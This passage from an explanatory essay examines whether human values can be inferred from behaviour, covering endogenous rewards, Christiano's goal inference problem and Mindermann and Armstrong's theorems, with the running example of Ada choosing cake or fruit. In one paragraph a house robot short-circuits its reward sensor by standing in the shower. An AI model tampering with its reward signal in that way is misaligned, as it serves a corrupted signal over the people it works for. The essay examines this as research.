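log 0.8 + V(after "some") − 0

where the 0 is the value once the response has ended. In the total, V(after "some") cancels, which leaves log 0.4 + V(prompt). "Some fruit" gets log 0.1 + V(prompt). The difference is log 4, or 1.39 again. In general, the endogenous reward of a response is α times its log-probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Ranking several answers to one prompt by this reward therefore means ranking them by how likely the model was to write them.

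Li and colleagues accept the implication that responses common in the training data get higher rewards. How well frequency indicates quality depends on the subject. Levine, in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, points out that an ordinary language model finds the right answer to a mathematics problem more likely than a wrong one only because people typed wrong answers less often. He describes a language model as a model of people, or most literally of the buttons they press on keyboards. He considers such a model very useful for predicting how people will react, but he thinks reinforcement learning should supply the goal. In his group's experiments, the engineers wrote the rewards.

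The better defence of the endogenous reward is that one can ask the model to predict people's judgements as well as their behaviour. Some existing methods show a model a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Li and colleagues treat these methods as special cases of their formula. The reward then depends on how people would judge the answer rather than how often they write it. A mimic of Ada might predict that she eats cake on 80 per cent of evenings, and also that, if someone asked her what she wished she had eaten, she would answer "fruit". This strongly supports the proposal, because the mimic would then contain evidence about which of her choices she regrets. But the two questions produce opposite rewards and the formula applies equally to both, so someone has to decide that Ada's stated wish is a better guide to her values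 than what she eats.

### What the guarantees cover

Li and colleagues concede that nobody can recover the true reward from demonstrations, even with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, because many rewards lead to the same policy. They therefore make no claim about how close the endogenous reward is to the true one. Their first theorem is about comparing two responses to the same prompt, where the unknown prompt term cancels. If the writers are Boltzmann-rational, a perfect mimic would get these comparisons right. That may be enough for someone choosing between finished answers, even though the reward for each token remains undetermined.

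Real mimics are imperfect, and the guarantee weakens quickly as responses get longer. Let ε be the largest difference between the model's log-probability and the writers' for any token in any context. For responses of H tokens, the predicted probability that people prefer one answer to the other is then off by at most αHε/2. With α at 1, ε at 0.01 and 100 tokens, the error could be as large as 0.5. At 200 tokens the bound is 1, which is no guarantee because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A low average error during training doesn't ensure a small ε either, because the theorem uses the largest error.

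The second theorem concerns a model that developers train further by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward. Li and colleagues bound how much less reward the model earns than the demonstrator. The bound grows as H²ε for plain imitation and as Hε after reinforcement learning, so they conclude that the extracted reward removes the compounding of mistakes described earlier. They also report improved results on mathematics benchmarks. Both bounds are upper limits, though, so they don't prove that the retrained model is better in every case. Developers also can't repeat the gain, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward they used, and Li and colleagues show that another round would return the same policy.

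A program that maximises log π can improve on mimicking Ada by removing her mistakes. It chooses cake every evening, because 0.8 is greater than 0.2. If her reward for cake really is 1.39 and her reward for fruit is 0, she averages 1.11 an evening and the program gets 1.39. Christiano thought that going beyond mimicry in this way would require an explicit model of the mistakes. The Boltzmann assumption is that model, since it classifies the less common choice as the error. If the rewards are the other way round and Ada keeps giving in to temptation, she averages 0.28 an evening and the program gets 0, because it never chooses the fruit she wants.

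Christiano anticipated this in the exchange under Sotala's post. He expected that most existing methods, and perhaps all, would converge on the "modal human policy" given unlimited data and a sufficiently rich set of states. Under that policy, the program would do whatever the person was most likely to do in each situation.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations among the assumptions behind the endogenous reward. That assumption is plausible for worked solutions by good mathematicians, but much less so for a large collection of web pages, whose writers had different aims and often made mistakes.

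*LC-ERD* (2026) claims to remove the ambiguity that Li and colleagues concede. It selects the reward with the smallest norm, a measure of overall size, from all those that fit the data under the maximum-entropy assumption, and shows that this reward is unique. For Ada's single choice, the smallest pair of rewards with a gap of 1.39 is +0.69 for cake and −0.69 for fruit, which would mean she dislikes fruit exactly as much as she likes cake. She may enjoy both, and her choices are no evidence against that. The rule gives a definite answer, but researchers would need a separate reason to think that people's rewards are as small as possible.

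### Measuring a person against ordinary behaviour

The Boltzmann formula treats an even split as the behaviour of someone with no preference. Yet people who don't care which dessert they get may still take the nearest one, or the one they had last time. A *behavioural prior*, written π₀, replaces the even split with a model of what people ordinarily do. For a single choice, the person's policy is then

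π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(r(s, a)/β)

and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) + a term that is the same for every action

The reward now explains only how the person departs from ordinary behaviour. The constant β sets how much reward it takes to produce a given departure.

Developers already use this relationship when they train chat assistants on human preferences. As Li and colleagues explain, the usual objective is to maximise a learned reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. This penalty discourages strange answers that happen to score well. The policy that best meets the objective has exactly the form above, with the starting model as π₀. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the relationship in reverse.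 It trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and developers can then calculate an implicit reward from the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the starting model's.

Some inverse reinforcement learning methods also use a baseline. Ziebart and colleagues' method spreads probability as evenly as possible over paths, and relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning modifies it to stay as close as possible to a baseline distribution. *Beyond Imitation* measures the reward for each token relative to a baseline. The discriminator in adversarial imitation computes the same kind of ratio, but its baseline is a mimic that keeps changing.

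This addition is attractive to anyone who hopes to extract values from mimics. A pre-trained language model could mimic a population, and a copy fine-tuned on one person's writing could mimic that person. Comparing the two might cancel out the habits and errors that everyone shares and leave what is particular to her.

For Ada, the calculation takes one line. Her odds of choosing cake are 4 to 1. With β at 1, the reward gap is the logarithm of her odds divided by the population's:

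| Population taking cake | Population's odds | Ada's odds ÷ population's | Reward gap (cake − fruit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 | +1.39 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.67 | +0.98 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.44 | −0.81 |

Every row predicts that Ada takes cake on 80 per cent of evenings, so observing her further cannot show which row is right. Changing β would change the size of the gaps but not their signs. Her behaviour counts as a preference for cake in a population that takes cake 60 per cent of the time, but as a preference for fruit in one that takes it 90 per cent of the time.

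The last row might well be correct. Perhaps most people take cake without thinking because the canteen puts it at the front of the counter, and Ada reaches past it more often than they do. The prior then removes a shared bias that the plain Boltzmann formula would have mistaken for a taste. But if nearly everyone takes cake because they love it, and Ada loves it only a little less, the prior removes a value she shares with them. The problem is worse for things people care about more. Ada steps back from oncoming traffic about as reliably as everyone else, so her reward for staying alive, measured against the population, comes out close to zero.

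Levine uses a similar comparison but avoids this difficulty. In his experiments, the *advantage* of a token is how much better it is than the average token people would have written in its place. The engineers have already specified what counts as better, so ordinary behaviour only sets the zero point of the scale. When the reward itself has to come from the comparison, the choice of population determines what counts as a preference, and Ada could reasonably be compared with her family, her town, or people on a diet. To choose among them, someone would already have to know how much of each group's cake-eating comes from liking cake.

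## The case that behaviour alone leaves a person's values open

Changing the comparison population moved Ada's reward gap from +1.39 to −0.81 without changing any forecasts. Someone had to choose the population, and observing Ada for longer would not have helped them choose. Critics of the proposal think every method of extracting values from a mimic has this problem. They assume for the sake of argument that a program predicts Ada perfectly, and ask how it would then work out what she wants.

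### The easy goal inference problem

In Christiano's "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of the person's behaviour. Ada's table covers evenings she will never live through, including the wedding and the toothache. Since speaking is an action, it also contains her answer to any question. The observer still has to work out what she wants, which Christiano considers very tough even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

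He chose this version because he expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictors of people, and he wants to know what work will remain.

Better prediction can't identify Ada's mistakes. Developers normally improve a model by reducing its prediction errors, but the lookup table has none, and a program that follows it can only mimic her. To serve Ada better than she serves herself, the program must depart from the table where she made a mistake, but the table doesn't show which entries those are. Finding them requires an error model, an explicit account of how her actions depart from what would serve her values. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because it determines which of her habits the program should drop and which it should keep.

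Existing error models are crude. Some add random noise to the observer's measurements, and others assume that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. Christiano accepts that these models are good enough in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they will do for designing a city or running a company. In general, he expects a description of human imperfections to be no easier to write than a complete description of human behaviour. There is also no obvious ideal to measure the imperfections against. He thinks the most likely principled answer to "what is the human brain optimizing?" is something like reproductive success, which few people would accept as a statement of what they want.

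Christiano shows that nobody has a method, which is weaker than showing that none could work. Mindermann and Armstrong tried to prove the stronger claim for methods that use only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the person's policy is known and deterministic, with one action for each situation. Ada's choices look random, but they can fit this assumption if the state includes whatever determines her choice each evening. For example, the state could include a hidden number from 1 to 10, with Ada choosing cake on 1 to 8 and fruit on 9 and 10.

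Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. With such a planner, Ada could want cake, fruit or no dessert at all and still behave the same way. Behaviour hardly constrains the planner either, since any planner that produces Ada's policy from at least one reward is compatible with what she does.

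Mindermann and Armstrong call the proof trivial, but the ambiguity it exposes is worse than the kinds researchers already knew about. When the planner is known, the rewards that fit a policy differ only by potential shaping, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and watching the person in different surroundings can narrow them further. When the planner is unknown, new surroundings may not help, because the lookup table already covers them all.

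Three pairs of planner and reward fit every policy, and Mindermann and Armstrong call them degenerate:

- An *indifferent planner* with a reward of zero everywhere. Ada has habits but no wants.
- A *greedy planner*, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever Ada does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Ada wants to do exactly what she does.
- An *anti-greedy planner*, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever Ada does and 0 for anything else. Ada hates everything she does and picks it for that reason.

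An assistant that adopted the zero reward would have no reason to bring her any particular dessert, or any dessert at all. If it adopted the greedy planner's reward, it would copy her. If it adopted the anti-greedy planner's reward, it would do anything except what she would do, so it might push her into the traffic she steps back from.

In an earlier post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong used a planner that looks ahead and is "fully anti-rational". A grandmaster with this planner would win every game while trying to lose.

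The same ambiguity appears in cases where both readings are believable, unlike the stories about Ada and the grandmaster. Jessica Taylor, commenting on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), suggested that people might like apples, or they might not like them and only act as if they do because of some irrationality. An observer could consider every possible model of irrationality, including the correct one, and still be unable to tell which is true, however much data they had. When Taylor pointed him to Christiano's post, Armstrong replied that he had rediscovered the same ideas.

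### Four accounts of Ada's evenings

Any account of how Ada decides has to produce her log-odds of 1.39 for cake. At least four accounts do, and they disagree about her reward:

| How Ada decides | Log-odds of cake | Reward gap (cake − fruit) | Better dessert for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, temperature 1 | gap | +1.39 | Cake |
| Boltzmann-rational, temperature 2 | gap ÷ 2 | +2.77 | Cake |
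| Prefers the worse option, temperature 1 | −gap | −1.39 | Fruit |
| Temperature 1, plus a temptation that adds 2 | gap + 2 | −0.61 | Fruit |

The difference between the table's two temperatures affects Ada's inferred priorities only if she is more careless about some choices than others. If she is equally careless about everything, doubling the temperature doubles all her inferred rewards and leaves her priorities unchanged. But suppose she chooses coffee over tea 80 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and chooses cake over fruit equally often at dinner. If her temperature at dinner is also 1, she prefers cake to fruit as strongly as she prefers coffee to tea. If her temperature at dinner is 2, her preference for cake is twice as strong, and a friend who could give her only one of her favourites should choose the cake.

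The last two accounts reverse the preference. Bringing cake would then give Ada the dessert that is worse for her.

More evenings won't help her sister choose among the four. She might begin by giving the accounts probabilities of 40, 20, 10 and 30 per cent, in the order of the table. Each evening is equally likely under every account, so after 100 evenings, or a million, the probabilities are still 40, 20, 10 and 30. She remains 60 per cent confident that cake is better for Ada. When she considered only one planner, the same 100 evenings moved her odds by a factor of more than 10³⁶. Mindermann and Armstrong explain the difference with a formula:

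P(policy | reward) = Σ P(policy | reward, planner) × P(planner)

The sum runs over all planners, so without a probability for each planner, the left-hand side is undefined and the behaviour is not evidence for or against any reward. They compare this with David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

The sister could test these accounts against Ada's choices in other situations. Suppose the lookup table shows that when Ada orders dessert a day ahead, she picks cake 35 per cent of the time. The temptation account predicts this if the temptation works only when the cake is in front of her, because removing the added 2 leaves a gap of −0.61, which gives 35 per cent. The account with a temperature of 1 and a fixed liking for cake still predicts 80 per cent, so it fails. Most people would conclude that Ada wants fruit but gives in to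 temptation at the table.

That conclusion is sensible, but the lookup table doesn't require it. Ada may enjoy cake more but be swayed, when she plans ahead, by an image of herself as a healthy eater. Then her reward gap is +1.39 throughout, and a bias of −2 affects her orders instead of her dinners. Both explanations predict an 80 per cent chance of cake at the table and 35 per cent a day ahead. The extra data rule out the simplest explanation, but the sister still has to decide whether the order or the dinner was the mistake.

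A person who is still learning what she likes presents a similar difficulty. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. The user keeps a range of beliefs about each option, draws one estimate at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest estimate. A biased user misreads some outcomes. Suppose one restaurant pleases Ada on 70 per cent of visits and another on 30 per cent, but she recalls a good meal as good only 20 per cent of the time and a bad meal as good 80 per cent of the time. She will remember a good meal after 38 per cent of visits to the first and 62 per cent of visits to the second. Her choices then follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased diner whom the restaurants actually please 38 and 62 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an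 observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which diner made them, however long the record.

They also report an encouraging result about confirmation bias, in which a user discounts evidence against what she already believes. If the observer makes a confident user's favourite option fail many times in a row, she gives it up if she is unbiased and keeps choosing it if she is strongly biased. This test separates two kinds of user that the researchers have described in advance. It doesn't solve the easy goal inference problem, since Ada's lookup table already lists what she would do after any number of staged failures. The observer still has to assume something about the form her bias takes to make progress.

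### How much a wrong guess can cost

An assistant that doesn't know Ada's reward might still try to limit the damage. The usual measure of damage is *regret*, the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) that shows a limit on how much caution can help.

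Everitt and colleagues consider a machine whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the maximum reading. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't infer that the shower is bad, because the shower reading might be correct and the readings from its other activities wrong.

The proof pairs every reward function R, with values between 0 and 1, with its complement 1 − R. A policy's total rewards under the two functions over t steps add up to t, so a policy that does well under R must do badly under 1 − R. For Ada, let R give 1 for cake and 0 for fruit, and let the assistant bring cake with probability q. Its regret per evening is 1 − q if R is right and q if the complement is right. These add up to 1, so the larger is at least a half, and it equals a half only if the assistant chooses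 by tossing a coin. The greatest possible regret is 1. In general, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the greatest regret possible for any policy.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a separate theorem of the same kind, which measures regret as a share of the available reward. In the simplest example, an agent can move between two states, only one of which is valuable. If it doesn't know which, the most it can guarantee is half the available reward, by alternating between them.

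The lowest regret that hedging can guarantee is a half. An assistant that settles on the wrong reward can do much worse. If it decides that Ada likes cake and brings her cake every evening, but she wants fruit, its regret is the full 1.

These are worst cases, and a person who thinks some rewards are more plausible than others can expect to do better. If Ada's sister is 90 per cent sure of the cake reward, bringing cake has an expected regret of only 0.1. The theorem is a problem for her only if she has to explain where the 90 per cent came from, because she can't have got it from Ada's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, because the observed reward has no connection with the true one when every kind of corruption is allowed. They conclude that researchers should specify the connection more precisely.

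### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An observer might likewise choose the shortest description of a planner and a reward that together produce Ada's behaviour. The pair "she likes cake but chooses carelessly" seems simpler than a pair in which she loathes everything she does.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose the shortest program for Ada's whole policy is 1,000,000 bits long. If a planner and reward fit her, applying the planner to the reward produces her policy, and the instruction to do this might take 50 bits. No pair that fits can therefore be shorter than 999,950 bits, because adding the instruction would then give a program for the policy shorter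 than 1,000,000 bits.

Degenerate pairs can be built by adding a little code to the program for the policy. The indifferent planner needs a line that discards the reward and runs the program. The greedy pair needs a line that gives a reward of 1 when an action matches the program's output, and a loop that picks the action with the highest reward. If these additions add 100 bits, the degenerate pairs are 1,000,100 bits long, at most 150 bits longer than the shortest possible pair. They are therefore among the simplest explanations of any person's behaviour.

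The same method shows that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. For any pair that fits Ada, we can negate the reward and have the planner flip the sign of whatever reward it receives. The two changes cancel, so the new pair produces the same behaviour. Flipping the signs adds at most a few bits to the description, and flipping them again restores the original pair, so the two descriptions must be about the same length.

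There is no reason to expect the correct sign to have an advantage of even a few bits. A planner that seeks the highest reward is about the same length as one that seeks the lowest cost, and "cake 1, fruit 0" is exactly as long as "cake 0, fruit 1".

### What they proved and what they conjectured

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that the degenerate pairs fit the behaviour, that they are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits, and that a reward and its negative are about equally simple. The last two results assume a reasonable programming language. Their conclusion that an observer who prefers simplicity would end up with a degenerate pair also requires that the pair people would recognise as correct be much more complex, which they offer as a conjecture.

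The conjecture is essential because explanations that are "nearly as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. The standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. If the correct pair were 150 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, the prior would favour it by a factor of 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, and the observer would get the right answer.

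The proofs don't rule out that the correct pair is the shortest. Suppose Ada's brain pursues a reward using a biased planner. The shortest description of her behaviour may then be that planner applied to that reward. A degenerate pair would have to contain both and add a wrapper, which would make it longer.

Mindermann and Armstrong give three arguments that the correct pair is complex. The first is based on how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the strength of each such effect in every situation. But the policy already contains the effects on behaviour, so it is complex too. The argument supports the conjecture only if the account contains a great deal that the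 policy does not.

Their evidence about human judgement comes closer to showing this. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects how people describe their own values. If an account of Ada requires 1,000 judgements about what counts as a mistake, and each could reasonably go either way, it needs about 1,000 bits that her behaviour doesn't supply. I find this the most persuasive of the three arguments, but it doesn't quite establish the conjecture, because people can disagree about a question that has a correct and simple answer.

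Finally, they point out that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour and haven't found one. They call this indicative rather than conclusive, which seems right, since nobody has searched through programs in order of length.

The argument also seems to prove too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and that division also has degenerate versions, such as laws that list everything that ever happens and need no initial conditions. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But physicists can test a proposed law by setting up new initial conditions and checking whether it still holds, whereas nobody can give Ada a new reward and see what her old planner does with it. Physicists who only want predictions also don't need to settle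 the division, while an assistant meant to correct Ada's mistakes does.

The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the correct pair were simpler than all the degenerate ones, the pair with the opposite reward would be within a few bits of it.

### Changing the measure of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Mindermann and Armstrong admit that their result fails in some languages. If a language represents the correct account of Ada by the single symbol 0 and makes every other account extremely long, the simplest account is the correct one. They therefore require a language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, finding the action with the highest reward and flipping a sign. Ordinary programming languages can do this. Researchers have not agreed on what makes a language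 reasonable, so a critic could still object, but a language chosen to make the correct account short would already have to contain knowledge of people.

This may be why the correct account feels simple. "She gave in to temptation" is a short explanation for anyone who already has the idea of temptation. Mindermann and Armstrong compare such judgements to social skills, which come easily to people but are very hard to program.

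Another option is to count running time as well as length. The greedy pair then looks wasteful, because its planner runs the whole policy again for every action it evaluates. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong show that most of this waste disappears if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. The planner detects that the reward is just the policy in a wrapper, extracts the policy and runs it once. The indifferent planner doesn't have this problem, since it only ever runs the policy.

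Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either. The indifferent planner comes with the simplest possible reward, and the greedy and anti-greedy planners are as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But an observer could meet that requirement with a description that is no closer to the truth, in which Ada acts out of habit and wants nothing on weekdays, and at weekends wants to do exactly what she does. Her weekday behaviour would then add complexity to the planner, and her weekend behaviour would add it to the reward.

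The proofs cover only these measures. Rohin Shah writes in a note on Armstrong's post that they don't clearly extend to every method machine learning uses to favour simple models, though he takes them as a sign that those methods would fail too.

### Ruling out perverse planners

Many readers think a little common sense would solve the problem. One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that he had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was enough to rule out reward functions under which he wanted to be stabbed or didn't care whether he was. Another commenter proposed requiring the planner to be much better than random at getting what the person wants.

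This requirement excludes the anti-rational planners, and with them the flipped version of any pair in which the person is competent. The bound of half the worst-case regret no longer applies, because its proof requires that the opposite of every possible reward also be possible. If the sister had only the two Boltzmann-rational accounts of Ada left, she could bring cake with zero regret.

The requirement discards the wrong accounts. The greedy planner passes, since on that account Ada always gets exactly what she wants. The temptation account fails if the requirement applies to each decision separately, because someone who wants fruit but eats it on only 20 per cent of evenings gets what she wants less often than if she flipped a coin. Yet this is how we ordinarily describe people who struggle with a diet, and a method that rules out that description will bring cake to every dieter who often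 gives in, because it will conclude that they want it.

If the requirement applies only to Ada's life as a whole, it is consistent with the temptation account and many others. A temptation of strength t gives a reward gap of 1.39 − t. If t is 1, she still prefers cake, by 0.39. If t is 1.39, she is indifferent, and if it is 2, she prefers fruit. She could be sensible in the rest of her life in any of these cases, so the sister can't infer t from Ada's general competence.

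In the discussion, Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints rule out many rewards, including the ones in his post, but he denied that they are enough to narrow the choice to a safe or reasonable one. He argued that someone who kept adding examples until only the right reward remained would in effect have written that reward by hand. Another commenter questioned whether "better than random" is true of people. If human actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, a program built on that assumption might infer that people want that future.

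The next section discusses whether modest assumptions can do better when researchers choose them carefully. Mindermann and Armstrong hoped so, and their theorems are not evidence against it.

### Looking inside the brain

The theorems concern behaviour, and two people can behave identically for different reasons. An observer who could examine Ada's brain might look for the simplest account of how it works rather than the simplest account of her behaviour. This is a serious reply to the theorems because it adds evidence that the lookup table lacks. If the observer sees the brain comparing the expected pleasure of two desserts, the observer has grounds to reject the claim that Ada follows a list of habits and wants nothing.

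Armstrong's post gives an example in which knowing an agent's entire program doesn't settle what the agent wants. The agent keeps pressing the left button until an outsider presses a third button, which makes it switch to the right one. Each further press of the third button makes it switch again. Three descriptions fit this program exactly: the agent wants to press the left button and the outsider interferes with it, the agent wants to press the right button and the outsider frees it from a constraint, or the third button changes what the agent wants.

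One commenter objected that the example leaves out biology. They argued that if pressing the third button made a person less evolutionarily fit, it damaged them, and we should prefer the interpretation that it overrode their original wants. This gives a definite answer, but only by treating evolutionary fitness as the standard for what is good for a person. Christiano had already pointed out that reproductive success isn't the answer people are looking for.

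People have their own versions of the third button, such as manipulative advertisements, drugs and brain surgery. The lookup table includes what Ada would do after each of these. Mindermann and Armstrong note that a program could naively conclude that people like whatever manipulative advertising leads them to buy. Another reading is that the advertisement overrides what they want without changing it. A brain scan would show what the advertisement altered, but someone would still have to judge whether the altered part belonged to the person's values or to the way she acts on them.

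The same question arises for Ada without outside interference. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a circuit that adds 2 to the log-odds of cake whenever she can see one. If the circuit is a temptation, her reward gap is −0.61 and she wants fruit, but if it is part of how much she likes cake, the gap is +1.39 and she wants cake. The neuroscientist's measurement is correct either way. Further facts might make one reading more natural. For example, the same circuit might also drive cravings that Ada gets no pleasure from satisfying. But that would support the temptation reading only if pleasure is a better guide to her values than craving, which the scan can't establish. Christiano thought that progress in cognitive science might settle what a person wants, but that it was much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

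## The case that added assumptions about people can close the gap

Ada's behaviour is consistent with her loathing cake and eating it for that reason. Her sister has never considered this possibility, so she must be relying on something she believed about people before she began watching. Some researchers accept Mindermann and Armstrong's theorems but think that beliefs like hers can supply the information that behaviour lacks. The theorems describe an observer who prefers simpler explanations but assumes nothing about people. Real observers assume much more, and they seem to infer each other's aims every day with little trouble. If psychologists can find out what people assume, engineers may be able to build the same assumptions into a machine.

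### Running a plan backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a calculation. The observer starts with a *generative model*, a recipe that produces behaviour from goals. In this recipe a person has a goal, knows the surroundings and usually takes an efficient route. Bayes's rule then runs the recipe backwards:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

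The first factor on the right comes from a Boltzmann-rational planner that receives a small penalty for every step until it reaches the goal. The second is the prior over goals.

Suppose Ada is walking towards a fence with a bakery and a fruit stall on the far side. Going through a gap in the fence is two minutes quicker than walking round it if she is heading for the bakery, but one minute slower if she is heading for the stall. Ada walks round. If each minute costs one unit of reward and her temperature is 1, she would do this 12 per cent of the time when heading for the bakery and 73 per cent of the time when heading for the stall. If her sister thought the two destinations equally likely beforehand, the sister should now be 86 per cent sure that Ada wants fruit. This inference depends on the assumption that Ada prefers short routes. If her sister instead assumed a planner that prefers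 long routes, she should be only 23 per cent sure after seeing the same walk.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed participants animations of a dot moving through a maze, and said that each dot was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people rated three possible goals while the path was still unfolding. In the second, another 16 saw a whole path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make several journeys and predicted its route from a new starting place. The researchers compared the average ratings with four models, which differ in what they assume about goals:

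| Assumption about the alien's goal | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the latest step points towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The numbers are correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match. The last model is a crude rule of thumb that considers only the latest step, yet it nearly ties for first place in Experiment 1, so high correlations there are weak evidence that people work backwards from a plan to a goal. Trials where the models' predictions differ provide stronger evidence. When an alien had walked round an obstacle with a gap in it, and its latest step suited two goals equally, participants rated the goal that explained the detour nearly twice as likely as the other, whereas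 the rule of thumb predicts about equal ratings.

No single assumption about goals does well in all three experiments. The model with changing goals fits best in the first two but poorly in the third, where only the model with a stop on the way fits well. People evidently adjust their assumptions to the task, and an engineer who wanted to copy them would also need to know how they do this.

The correlations measure only agreement with other observers. On this view, human judgement is a reasonable thing to match, because the missing assumptions are the ones people actually use. But the instructions helped the participants by telling them that the dots were pursuing goals, which already excludes Mindermann and Armstrong's indifferent planner.

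### Inferring instead of copying

*Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* describes an experiment designed to distinguish understanding another person from imitation that only looks like understanding. In a brain scanner, 43 participants watched two players choose between slot machines that paid out food. The players were computer programs, though the participants believed they were real people. All the machines gave the same three foods, but with different odds, and the participants never saw which food came out. One player shared the participant's tastes and the other had very different ones. On a third of the trials, the participants chose a machine themselves, knowing they might be asked to eat the food it gave.

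A participant could copy the player with similar tastes and pick the machines that the dissimilar player avoided. Reversing a player's ranking swaps the best and worst machines but leaves the middle one in place. Yet participants chose the middle machine less often after watching the dissimilar player than after watching the similar one. A model that estimated each machine's odds from the player's choices and tastes predicted nearly every participant's choices better than a model that copied or reversed.

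This is good evidence that people do more than imitate, but the participants only had to work out the odds on the machines. They already knew what the players liked from an earlier task, in which they watched the players choose between pairs of foods. That earlier task is closer to inferring values, and every participant ranked the players' preferences correctly. It was also easy, since anyone who assumes that people pick the food they prefer can work out the ranking from the choices. Ada's sister cannot be sure that this assumption holds at the dinner table.

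### Failed plans and unnoticed doors

A Boltzmann-rational planner makes random mistakes when it acts, whereas people more often go wrong earlier, because they haven't thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this failure to think ahead with a simulated person who searches for a plan until a randomly chosen budget of effort runs out, follows the unfinished plan to a promising point, and then plans again from there.

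Their method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, infers the goal as the person moves:

1. Begin with many guesses, each of which pairs a possible goal with a plan.
2. When the person acts, extend any guess whose plan has run out by simulating another round of limited planning.
3. Give more weight to the guesses that predicted what the person did.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, discard the poor ones and make varied copies of the good ones.

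The total weight on each goal is its estimated probability. The program doesn't work out the best route to every goal in advance, so it is much faster than ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on large problems.

In one maze used to test Sequential Inverse Plan Search, three coloured gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. A player ignores the door to the red gem and uses a key on the first door to the blue one. The player can no longer reach the blue gem, because they should have collected two other keys first. If we assumed that people always reach their goals, we would have to conclude that the player never wanted the blue gem. Sequential Inverse Plan Search identifies it as the player's goal, because somebody who wanted it and planned only a few moves ahead would act this way.

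Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge ten such paths, six of them clumsy or unsuccessful. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, against 0.51 for a method with a Boltzmann-rational planner. This was only a pilot study, but the researchers also tested the program on paths from five human players whose real goals were known. Three quarters of the way through a path, it ranked the real goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem mazes and 73 per cent of the time in a puzzle about spelling words with blocks. Guessing would have been right 33 and 20 per cent of the time. So an imperfect account of how people plan can still lead to the right goal, provided the goal is on the list the program chooses from. The researchers wrote that list, which contained only three gems or five words, so the program could not have identified other motives,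 such as wanting to lose or enjoying the sound of a key in a lock.

People can also plan sensibly with a mistaken picture of their surroundings. A pedestrian in a bicycle lane has probably not noticed the lane, but an observer who assumes she noticed it might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, therefore infer a person's reward together with her *construal*, the simplified version of the situation that she uses to plan. They simulated a walker who prefers a pink goal to a yellow one but doesn't notice that some blocks have openings. In two mazes out of three, she can't reach the pink goal without using an opening, so she goes to the yellow one. Standard inverse reinforcement learning confidently infers that she prefers yellow, while the joint method correctly infers that she prefers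 pink.

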